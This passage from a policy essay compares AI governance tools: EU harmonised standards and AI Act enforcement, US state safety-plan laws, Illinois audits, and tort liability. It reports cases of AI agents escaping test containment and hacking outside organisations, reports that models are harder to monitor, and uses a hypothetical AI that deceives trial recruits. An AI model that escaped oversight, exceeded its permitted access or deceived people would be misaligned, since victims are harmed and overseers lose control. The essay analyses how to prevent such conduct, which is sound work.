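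The delays seriously weaken the argument that experts can keep rules up to date better than legislators can. The Commission seems to agree that the system is too slow. In October 2026 it proposed cutting the average time to develop a European standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*. The proposal would also clarify when the EU can fall back on "common specifications" if a standard is not ready. ASME took about four years to develop its boiler code, but boilers were a mature technology, whereas ChatGPT was not yet on the market four years before the Commission's proposal.

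### Separate rules for general-purpose models

A committee can at least design a test for recruitment software, because the software has a single purpose. A general-purpose model is harder to test because it can write code, answer medical questions and run an agent, often inside another company's product. The AI Act therefore sets separate rules for these models, which require neither a CE mark nor assessment by a notified body. Every provider must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, and most must also keep technical documentation.

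Providers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties under Article 55. The category covers models above the Act's compute threshold, and the Commission can add smaller ones. CSIS found that the EU regime covers more models than any US state law and a wider set of harms, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

Article 55 imposes four duties:

- The provider must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave.
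- It must assess and reduce systemic risks.
- It must keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.
- It must give the model and its hardware adequate cybersecurity.

A Code of Practice spells out these duties for now, as no harmonised standard does. Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter commit to writing a safety framework, assessing each model's risks before release and sending the AI Office a report. The chapter also sets deadlines for reporting incidents, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other serious harms.

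The chapter also covers the company's internal organisation. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) discusses the chapter's Commitment 8, under which a provider has to assign four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The provider must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power to do their work. A regulator investigating an escaped agent should then be able to find out whose job it was to prevent the escape.

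Signing the Code is voluntary, but Article 55 binds providers whether they sign or not. Until a harmonised standard exists, signatories can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, while other providers must demonstrate it by other adequate means. Signing does not create a presumption of conformity, which only a harmonised standard can give. Breaking a commitment in the Code does not automatically break the law, since the Commission would still have to establish a breach of the Act. However, a company that ignored its own commitments would have a weak case that it had complied, and the Commission can take those commitments into account when it sets a fine. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

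### How far enforcement has gone

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Its powers get stronger with each step.

| Step | What the Commission can do | Use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Information request (Article 91) | Demand documents and explanations | Used since August |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so | None announced |
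| Measures (Article 93) | Require the provider to comply or reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model | None announced |
| Fine (Article 101) | Fine the provider up to 3% of its yearly sales | None announced |

The Commission can order an evaluation if the answers to an information request are insufficient. It does not have to use every step, so it could fine a provider for a breach without first restricting the model. It can also fine a provider for giving false or misleading answers.

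The Commission sent its first formal requests on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some covered safety, security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models already in use, and the Commission did not name the companies that received them. The others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the agents that had hacked outside organisations.

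Both companies told the Commission about the incidents before making them public, The Indian Express reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The AI Office judged the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays Euronews. By late November the Commission had asked for more. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

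In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. Such requests are the mildest of the Commission's powers, and the only one it had publicly used in the four months since those powers began.

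The Act also may not cover the incidents. It excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, and Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers contest its reach. According to Punto Informatico, a Commission official answered that the rules don't apply during testing but do apply once a model gets out and affects the EU market, as the official said had happened with Hugging Face. On that reading, the Act would apply to a model being tested only after containment had failed.

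Bloomberg's sources suggested another reading, that the companies may have failed to assess risks properly during internal research. This would be much closer to a containment rule, but the Commission would have to show that the research exemption didn't apply. That would be easier if the model being tested was already on sale, because the exclusion for testing covers only the period before a model goes on sale. If the Commission imposes a fine, a court will probably have to settle the question.

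### Private standards as public law

In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once its reference appears in the Official Journal, even though a private body wrote it and nobody has to follow it. EU judges can therefore interpret such a standard. The judgment also relied on the Commission's "detailed monitoring" of the standardisation work. The case arose after an Irish builder bought stone filling that contained pyrite, and the building cracked.

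In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two non-profit groups had asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards on toys and nickel, and the Commission had refused, citing copyright. The court ruled that the public interest in reading the law outweighed that objection. The ruling did not stop the sale of standards, and iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) still offers EN 18286 as a paid download. The Commission's October proposal would put standards developed under EU law into free repositories.

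Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, has used both judgments to attack how the EU makes AI standards. It complained to the Ombudsman that the process was "heavily unbalanced and dominated by a few large companies", and it asked for the experts' affiliations and their meeting minutes. The group argues that if standards are law, the public should know who writes them. Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026) warn in *Position* that established companies can capture technical standards and burden smaller rivals with costs they cannot absorb.

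The European Commission (2025) had already answered some of this criticism. It named consumer, trade union, children's rights and equality bodies that take part, and wrote that such groups were involved "much more than for other product safety regulations". The consumer body ANEC worked on EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. Some industry influence is also unavoidable, because companies know most about how their systems work. ASME's committee, for example, included two boiler manufacturers.

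The reply about secrecy is weaker. When Corporate Europe Observatory requested the experts' affiliations, Commission staff said they had no documents listing them. CEN and CENELEC must report every six months on how they have involved different groups, but it is hard to see how the Commission can check those reports without knowing whom the experts work for. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). None of this proves that companies have weakened the standards, but outsiders can't rule it out while the names and minutes stay private.

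Some of the decisions are also not technical, a problem that better representation would not solve. In the Lyon example, a statistician can calculate that the women's rate is 85% of the men's. But deciding whether 85% is good enough means judging how much unequal treatment people should have to accept, and a technical committee has no special authority to do that. The Commission acknowledged in its 2025 letter that putting fundamental rights into a product-safety law "might appear as a new challenge".

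The method has several safeguards, but they all apply after the committee has made its choice. The Commission can reject a standard, the European Parliament or a member state can object to one after publication, and a market surveillance authority can challenge a product even if it follows the standard. However, the Commission says it may not interfere in the technical content of a standard that meets the legal requirements. As fixed deadlines approach, the Commission will also be under pressure to accept whatever the committee delivers. It would be better for legislators, or the Commission through common specifications, to set limits on unequal treatment and let the committee work out how to measure it.

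A committee could also avoid the choice by requiring each company to set and justify its own limit. The Code of Practice does something similar for frontier models. Each provider defines its own risk levels and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, under the AI Office's supervision. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, The Future Society and other groups object that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify such claims, including those about training compute and test results.

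## Safety plans written by developers and checked by outside auditors

The US states of California, New York and Illinois require the largest AI developers to write their own safety plans, publish them and follow them. From 2028, Illinois will also require these developers to hire an outside auditor every year.

The argument for this approach is that developers know their systems best. Unlike legislators, a developer can see which safeguards failed last month and what its next model will probably be able to do. A committee that needs three years to write a standard will finish several generations of models too late. If each developer writes its own rules, they can fit its systems and change as quickly as the systems do, but the developer can no longer drop a promise quietly. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) finds that the major developers already publish safety plans voluntarily,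 though not all of them report enough. Compliance should therefore cost little for the companies that do.

These plans also cover the period before a model goes on the market, which the EU's AI Act may not cover. All three state laws require the plan to address a developer's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. A developer could include a containment rule in its plan.

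Publication alone has limits, however. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that companies have good reasons to keep many safety details confidential, and that outsiders would often need expert help to interpret them. An auditor can examine the confidential material and publish a conclusion that others can use.

### Three nearly identical laws

The main duties in all three states apply to developers that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year and have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* names OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies the Illinois law covers.

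The plan must address the same ten topics in each state. For example, the developer must describe how it decides that a model is dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it protects unreleased models from theft and how it responds to incidents. It must review the plan every year. If it makes a significant change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. It regularly sends a state office confidential summaries of the risks from internal use.

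The plan only has to deal with "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model helping somebody make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A $20 million loss from an agent breaking into a Barbadian bank would be far below the $1 billion threshold. A sensible developer would use the same safeguards against small and large break-ins, but the law doesn't require its plan to address the small ones.

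Four kinds of violation are common to all three laws:

- The developer fails to publish or send a required document, such as the plan.
- It breaks its own plan.
- It makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or about whether it is following the plan.
- It fails to report a serious incident.

A false statement isn't a violation if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. Only the state's attorney general can sue over these violations, for at most $1 million to $3 million each, so the hacked bank could not use these laws to recover its losses.

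The laws differ in some details. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each topic, while California and Illinois only require it to describe how it "approaches" each one. New York's law also creates a developer-funded office within the state's financial regulator. California and Illinois protect safety staff who report violations or serious dangers to the authorities, and large developers there must give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company.

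Much of the wording in the three state laws is the same so far, and one careful plan could probably satisfy all of them. Differing state rules are therefore a much smaller problem for AI developers than they were for boiler makers in 1910. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the laws as an "emerging patchwork", which is fair as a warning about the future.

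Earlier versions of two of the laws had stronger provisions. California legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030 to address opposition to SB 53, according to a State Assembly committee analysis. New York's original bill would have barred a developer from releasing a model that it had itself judged to pose an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. The amended law's list of violations contains no such ban, which would have been the closest thing in any of these laws to a safety standard for the model itself.

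### How a company can obey a weak plan

Suppose a careless developer's plan says that it will test whether its agents can escape from a test environment, and that managers will consider further safeguards if the agents escape in more than half of the runs. The agents escape in 400 of 1,000 runs. The developer can release the model, honestly report the result, and still have followed its plan in full.

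A more cautious developer promises that two engineers will check every test environment before agents run in it. One day only one engineer is available, and the test goes ahead without trouble. The developer has still broken its plan, and the attorney general can seek a penalty.

So the law can punish the safer company and not the more dangerous one. The cautious developer's lawyers will probably advise it to promise less next year. It could replace the rule about two engineers with a promise to "take appropriate steps", which is nearly impossible to break. California and Illinois would require it to publish a justification for the change, but no official in either state can reject that justification.

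There are some limits on how weak a plan can be. An attorney general could argue that a plan with almost nothing in it is not a "compliant document", and New York's demand for detail would make that argument easier to win. If the careless developer told the public that its agents were safely contained, its own test results would be strong evidence that it had broken the rule on false statements. Customers and journalists can compare published plans, and a limit of 50% would look terrible beside a rival's limit of one in ten thousand. But a developer that doesn't mind the criticism can openly set a bad limit without breaking any of these rules.

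The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) makes the same complaint in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, its proposal for a federal law. ARI argues that the state laws were necessary but "do not guarantee that frameworks meet a standard of adequacy". It adds that developers can now revise their safety commitments whenever they like.

### What an auditor can establish

Illinois's governor signed the state's law on 6 July 2026. The law firm Cooley (2026) describes it as part of a shift from making companies document how they manage risk to making them show that their processes work as intended. This is an improvement because, without an audit, nobody outside the cautious developer would know whether one engineer or two had checked the test environment unless an employee reported it.

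The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a developer's auditor to have experience working with experts on frontier model safety. The developer must give the auditor all the materials it reasonably needs, without redactions, but may require that sensitive documents be read on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The auditor then reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its duties, explains any material deviations, and assesses the company's internal controls. The lead auditor must sign the report.

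This audit checks compliance with the act's section on safety plans, which doesn't specify how safe a model must be. The careless developer's auditor would therefore have to report that the developer followed its plan. The auditor could recommend improvements only to the company's policies and processes for complying with the section. A frank auditor might still criticise the 50% limit, but the act doesn't require an opinion on it.

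The state also sees less than the auditor does. The developer must publish the report within 30 days and send it to the attorney general, but may first remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details. It must describe and justify each type of removal. If a removed passage shows a breach, the attorney general would probably have to go to court to get it. Massachusetts boiler inspectors, by contrast, send their reports directly to the state.

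Brundage and colleagues want audits to go further. Auditors would check a developer's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would examine the whole company, including its security, decision-making and the models it uses only internally. Some of the paper's co-authors work for organisations that might carry out these audits, such as METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, so the proposal could bring their employers business. The paper's description of what audits can and can't establish is still useful, and its claims there are quite modest.

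Brundage and colleagues set out four "AI Assurance Levels" for how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mainly judge a particular system. Level 1 is the best that anyone does today, and they recommend it as the starting point for all frontier AI. At level 2, their near-term goal for the most advanced developers, auditors see more non-public information, depend less on the company's word and examine risks across the whole organisation. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. Auditors would take progressively less for granted at these levels, and at level 4 they could rule out any significant deception by the company.

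The top level is hard to reach. Suppose a developer reports that its agents escaped containment in only 3 of 10,000 test runs. An auditor with the developer's report and access to the model can check whether the method makes sense and repeat some of the tests. If it can also read the original logs and interview staff, it can look for escapes that the developer failed to count. To rule out deception, it would have to be sure that the developer hadn't run another 10,000 tests and hidden the bad results. Records of how the developer used its computing power might reveal the missing tests, and Brundage and colleagues say auditors should see such records, but the auditor would then need to know that they were complete.

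An Illinois audit in 2028 will therefore catch carelessness much more reliably than fraud. Employees who know about hidden results may be the better defence against fraud, so the law's protection for whistleblowers is important.

Audits also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct finding can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. They want each finding to lapse automatically when its assumptions no longer hold, and they recommend automated monitoring between audits. Illinois requires one audit a year, which may be enough to check whether a company has a working safety team but is far too infrequent to check every new test environment.

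### What changed after Enron

Brundage and colleagues and ARI both take financial auditing as a model, particularly the system the United States created after the Enron scandal. Enron, an energy company, used partnerships to keep large debts out of its accounts and collapsed in December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. Enron paid Andersen for the audits and even more for consulting and other work, so Andersen risked losing all of that income if it challenged the accounts. Accounting firms were also largely responsible for reviewing one another's work.

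Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. It gave the job of hiring and overseeing a company's auditor to a committee of independent directors instead of the managers. It stopped auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit and required the lead partner on an audit to hand over the client after five years. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit body that inspects audit firms and can fine them or ban them from auditing listed companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal regulator, supervises the PCAOB.

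Companies still pay their own auditors after the reform, and Illinois has kept this arrangement for AI. A developer there may not make payment depend on the result, and neither side may have a "financial interest" in the other. The act doesn't define that term, so it is unclear whether a large consulting contract would count. A developer can also replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one the following year. The act creates no equivalent of the PCAOB and doesn't require auditors to hold a licence. Its penalties fall on developers, so an auditor who signs a sloppy report faces no penalty under the act.

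ARI's proposal would deal with most of these problems. Developers would pay into a fund run by the regulator, which would pay the auditors. No auditor could earn more than a set share of its income from one developer. Auditors would have to rotate, and the rules would limit how freely people could move between jobs at auditors and at the developers they examine. The government would accredit the auditors and inspect their work.

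| Audit | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who inspects the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company accounts before 2002 | Usually the company's managers | The company | Mostly other accounting firms |
| Company accounts since 2002 | A committee of independent directors | The company | The PCAOB |
| Safety plans in Illinois | The developer | The developer | Nobody, under the act |
| Safety plans in ARI's final phase | The developer chooses one and the government assigns another | Developers, through the regulator's fund | The government |

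The limit on income could be hard to apply because there are so few frontier developers. With a limit of 20%, an auditor that did no other work would need at least five of them as clients. ARI would adjust the limit to the size of the market, but a loose limit would let auditors depend on one or two companies for their income.

California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, also proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way for the public to report misconduct. An early version of SB 813, from the same year, would have given developers some protection from lawsuits if an approved private body had certified their models. Developers would then have sought certification voluntarily, but certificates would have become much more valuable, giving developers a stronger reason to look for a lenient certifier. ARI rejects such protection for developers. Under its proposal, passing an examination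 would never protect a developer from liability, and auditors would lose their own early protection once the public depended on their work.

A more basic difference from accounting is that a financial auditor checks a company's accounts against detailed standards the company did not write, while an AI auditor in Illinois largely checks a company against its own promises. Copying the PCAOB would make AI auditors more independent and more careful, but they would still have to pass a careless developer that promised little and kept its promises.

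### Who decides whether a plan is good enough

ARI proposes that a federal regulator set minimum standards for every plan, using developers' practice, independent research and its own technical analysis, and revise them on a fixed schedule. Developers would supply evidence but would not write the standards. The rules would cover companies that have used at least 10^26 operations to train a model and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

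Under ARI's proposal, accredited private auditors could eventually help check whether a developer follows its plan, but the government could never delegate the judgement of whether the plan meets the federal minimum. The state laws do not separate these two questions. If the minimum allowed escapes in no more than one run in ten thousand, the regulator could reject the careless developer's plan before anyone had to show that the developer had broken it.

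At first, government examiners would do all the checking, because ARI sees no healthy market of private auditors today. In the second phase, the government and one private auditor would both examine each developer in each area of risk. In the third phase, two private auditors would do most of this work, but the government would still do some examinations in every area to maintain its staff's skills. If two examinations of the same developer gave very different results, the regulator would investigate.

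The federal government could also order a developer to halt training, internal use or release in an emergency. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. Neither California's law nor Illinois's gives anyone this power, which is similar to a boiler inspector's power to take down a certificate.

The plan depends on a regulator that can judge frontier models as competently as their developers can, and that regulator would have to recruit from the same small group of experts as they do. ARI expects workload to become a problem before competence does, which seems optimistic. Its rule that standards may never fall below an earlier level could also cause trouble. ARI would allow a technical requirement to be relaxed if the public stayed equally safe, but there is no agreed way to measure that for a general-purpose model, so a regulator might keep a useless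 test for years because it couldn't prove that dropping it was harmless.

Even so, ARI has identified the right gap. Developers can describe what they are able to do, and auditors can check whether they did it, but neither should decide how much danger the public has to accept.

Congress has not settled any of this. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, was rewriting the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which she had written with the Republican Jay Obernolte. The new version would override only state AI laws that are less strict than the federal one. It would also expand incident reporting and add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Democrats won both chambers in November, so Trahan's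 version should have a better chance in the new Congress, but she will have to reintroduce it in January and President Trump could veto it.

If Congress required developers to publish safety plans but not to hire auditors, and overrode every state law on the subject, Illinois's audit requirement would disappear. Under Trahan's reported rewrite, it should survive because it would be stricter than the federal rule. ARI's approach would have a similar effect, because complying with federal law would satisfy a state requirement only if the federal rule covered the same conduct and protected people at least as well. Illinois's law already lets developers comply through a federal scheme, but only if that scheme requires independent audits at least as demanding as the state's.

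ARI notes that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a blueprint for federal legislation, so the largest developers no longer oppose federal rules as such. They have also accepted outside auditors in principle. According to the Associated Press, President Trump and six technology companies, including those three, signed a White House accord on 29 September that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties, whereas large developers in Illinois will be legally required to have an audit from 2028.

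## Liability and insurance in place of detailed rules

Standards, safety plans and audits all require somebody to decide in advance what a developer should do. Supporters of liability would leave that choice to the developer and make it pay if other people get hurt. Like supporters of safety plans, they argue that developers know their systems better than officials do. They add that developers who expect to pay for every escape have a financial reason to find out what prevents escapes.

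*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) argues for relying mainly on tort law, the part of civil law under which injured people sue for compensation. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, starts from the fact that a developer collects the revenue from a risky release while strangers bear much of the risk. Regulators could try to correct this with rules, but some would be too strict and others too lax. Rules are also better at enforcing established safety practices than at getting companies to look for new ones. Weil thinks established practices will not be enough, because nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI reliably safe.

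Even people who prefer regulation see advantages in the courts. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, point out that tort law covers a new technology without waiting for a statute. Companies may also find it harder to influence courts in 50 states than a single agency. In one of their examples, a company's model writes a computer worm during testing, and the worm escapes and damages machines around the world. They thought existing law could already make the company pay, provided it had been careless.

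### When skipping a precaution is negligent

The American judge Learned Hand gave the best-known test of negligence in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour with nobody aboard. Under the Hand test, a defendant is negligent if it skipped a precaution whose burden (B) is less than the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the loss it would cause (L).

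Suppose a developer could spend $10 million on a containment system that would eliminate a 1 in 1,000 chance of escaped agents doing $50 billion of damage. The expected harm without the system is $50 million, five times what the system costs, so skipping it is negligent.

Most precautions only reduce a risk, so their cost has to be compared with the reduction in expected harm. A system that halved the risk would be worth $25 million, and the developer should still buy it. One that removed a tenth of the risk would be worth only $5 million, and the developer could reasonably do without it.

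Courts rarely have numbers this good. They usually ask whether the defendant took reasonable care, and look at expert opinion, statutes and what other companies do. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, breaking a safety statute is often powerful or even conclusive evidence of negligence, and ignoring industry standards also counts heavily against a defendant. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) concludes that voluntary AI standards already have legal force in the United States for this reason. If most developers have two engineers check every test environment, a developer that has none do so will struggle to defend itself, even if no statute requires the check.

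### Precautions that a court cannot see

A negligence claim fails if the injured person can't identify a precaution that the developer should have taken. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares this with a road accident case, in which the court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth making in such a large car. He likewise expects courts to ask whether an AI developer ran the usual tests, but not whether it should have released the model at all.

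This matters because courts cannot judge some of the best precautions. Suppose the developer in the earlier example buys the system that halves its risk, leaving $25 million of expected harm. It could spend another $10 million on original research into containment, which would halve the risk again. That would prevent $12.5 million of expected harm, so the research is worth doing. But no other company does it, and no court would know it was missing. Under negligence, the developer has already taken reasonable care and will pay nothing if its agents escape, so the research saves it no money. Under strict liability, it pays for any escape, so the research cuts its expected bill by $12.5 million.

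The Brockton boiler, whose crack was supposedly undetectable, is an example of this gap. A manufacturer liable even for undetectable cracks would have had a reason to stop building boilers with lap joints.

Strict liability also gives the court less to decide. The court still has to establish that the AI system caused the harm and how much the harm cost, but it doesn't have to work out what reasonable care means for a technology that few people understand.

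American courts apply strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. Weil wants them to add frontier AI development to the list. Van der Merwe and colleagues think this is conceivable but warn that courts are reluctant to extend the list. Courts also usually decline to hold manufacturers strictly liable on this ground for dangerous objects that have left their control. A model's escape during its developer's own tests would therefore be a better candidate for strict liability than harm from a model that customers are using.

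Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, prefers negligence, mainly because models have benefits that developers aren't paid for. For example, an openly released model that finds software flaws may help some criminals but help many more people defend their systems. A court applying negligence can consider this protection, while strict liability makes the developer pay for the harm from the crimes without crediting it for the protection. Weil replies that governments should reward such benefits directly, through subsidies or prizes, instead of letting developers leave others to bear the harm.

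Ramakrishnan would also make negligence easier to prove. If a model plainly malfunctions, for instance by encouraging a child to commit suicide, the jury could infer carelessness from that behaviour alone. This would ease much of the evidence problem, and it seems a smaller step for a court than treating AI as abnormally dangerous, like dynamite. But a developer could still escape liability by showing that it took reasonable care, so it would have less reason to invent better safeguards.

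### Charging for near misses

Liability does not work well for a catastrophe. A company worth $100 billion loses everything whether it causes $200 billion of harm or $2 trillion, so it has no extra financial reason to prevent the larger disaster. In the worst cases, there might be no working court in which to sue.

Weil proposes making companies pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. When an AI system does limited harm in a way that suggests it could easily have done far more, he would have courts award punitive damages on top of compensation, to cover the larger risk that the company took.

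In his example, an AI system recruits people for a drug trial by deceiving them. One hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, so ordinary compensation comes to $10 million. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe, with average harm of $1 trillion. The expected harm is 0.002 × $1 trillion, or $2 billion, so each participant would receive another $20 million.

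That award covers the whole risk only if every deployment this dangerous leads to a near miss and a successful lawsuit. If one in ten did, the developer would expect to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk, so the award would have to be ten times as large. In general, each award has to equal the harm from a catastrophe divided by the number of near misses per catastrophe. With 1,000 near misses for every $1 trillion catastrophe, each award is $1 billion, which a large developer could pay. With only ten near misses, each award is $100 billion, which would ruin most companies. Weil accepts this limit and says governments may need to approve models before release if near misses turn out to be rare.

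Critics doubt that a jury could estimate the chance of a catastrophe that never happened. Weil replies that regulators have to make the same estimate, at least implicitly, when they decide how strict to be, and that a jury will know more because it has seen how the system failed. This reply is only partly convincing, because the award depends so heavily on the estimate. If one expert puts the chance at 0.2% and another at 0.002%, the award could be $2 billion or $20 million depending on which expert the jury believes, whereas a regulator could require better containment on either estimate.

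The legal obstacles are also large. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness. In *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, a summary of his longer paper, Weil concedes that no precedent bases them on harm that did not occur. The punitive damages in his example are also 200 times the compensation, whereas the US Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards above nine times would be constitutional. Weil thinks courts have the power to make the change but that legislation is more likely to achieve it. With a statute, developers would also know the rule before anyone got hurt.

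Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability works worse than negligence when a company might go bankrupt. He imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion in assets choosing between two ways to release a model. One has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The other is more profitable but has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so it picks the more profitable release. Under negligence, it might choose the safer one because a jury could then find that it had been careful and was not liable. Weil's near-miss awards would also differ between the two releases, because the expected harm is $10 billion for one and $50 billion for the other, but they would apply only if a near miss came first.

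Ramakrishnan's most serious objection is that liability can punish developers for learning about the risks they create. Suppose an employee writes a memo estimating a 0.2% chance of catastrophe. If something goes wrong, the memo becomes the plaintiffs' best evidence, whereas a company that never studied the question has no such memo to be used against it. Society relies on developers to discover these risks because few others can. Ramakrishnan therefore concludes that liability alone is "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse", and that government or independent experts must make sure developers investigate. Lawsuits uncover some information after harm has happened, but this is a poor substitute for studying the risk beforehand.

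Weil acknowledges that liability has limits. Nobody could easily sue over election interference, for example, and he accepts that some direct regulation may be needed, such as security rules to protect models from foreign governments.

### What European and American law provides

The European Union has moved some way towards strict liability. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly treats software, including AI, as a product and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

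The directive also helps claimants prove their case when the evidence is inside the company. If a claimant presents a plausible case, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court presumes a defect if the manufacturer refuses, if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

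A breach of a binding safety standard could therefore help a victim win compensation. But under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. A bank whose servers an agent has damaged cannot claim, because it is a company. A woman unfairly rejected by the Lyon company's recruitment software cannot claim either, because discrimination alone does not count as damage. Manufacturers can also usually avoid liability by showing that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. That defence weakens their incentive to discover new risks, and creating that incentive was Weil's main reason for wanting strict liability.

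The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, would have covered some of these cases by helping people prove negligence claims under national law. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had caused the AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and it did so later that year. Victims not covered by the Product Liability Directive still depend on each country's ordinary law.

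US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act on 29 September 2025, according to Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. Drug and Device Law Blog (2025) lists its four grounds for suing a developer: negligent design, negligent failure to warn, breaking an express warranty, and strict liability for a defect that makes the system unreasonably dangerous. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act* explains that individuals, groups of individuals and attorneys general could bring cases in federal court. The bill would also stop developers from using contracts to make customers give up their rights. It would override state law only where the two conflict.

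Drug and Device Law Blog objected to the bill in December 2025, arguing that Congress was drawing on chatbot lawsuits in which no court had yet decided who was liable. The bill gained more Senate supporters in 2026 but has not become law and will lapse when the current Congress ends in January.

Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, still a discussion draft, would make developers liable when an AI system causes harm through conduct that would be unlawful if a person did it, according to National Law Review. That should cover an AI agent that breaks into a bank's computers, since a person who did so would be committing a crime. The draft could also fill a gap that Ramakrishnan identifies in negligence law. If a developer's carelessness leads an AI sales agent to defraud a customer, the customer may have no claim, because negligence law covers purely financial losses only in narrow circumstances.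 The bill would leave state laws in place. It would probably need 60 votes in the Senate, and President Trump could veto it.

States may act sooner. MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* describes bills in Illinois, New York and elsewhere that would apply product liability to AI. Some states also offer companies legal protection if they follow a recognised risk-management framework. This encourages companies to adopt the framework but removes much of their incentive to exceed its requirements.

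### The chatbot lawsuits

The leading American cases concern chatbots and suicide. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued after her 14-year-old son became attached to a chatbot on the company's Character.AI app and killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed. She allowed product liability claims over defects in the app's design, rather than over the ideas and expression in the chatbot's messages.

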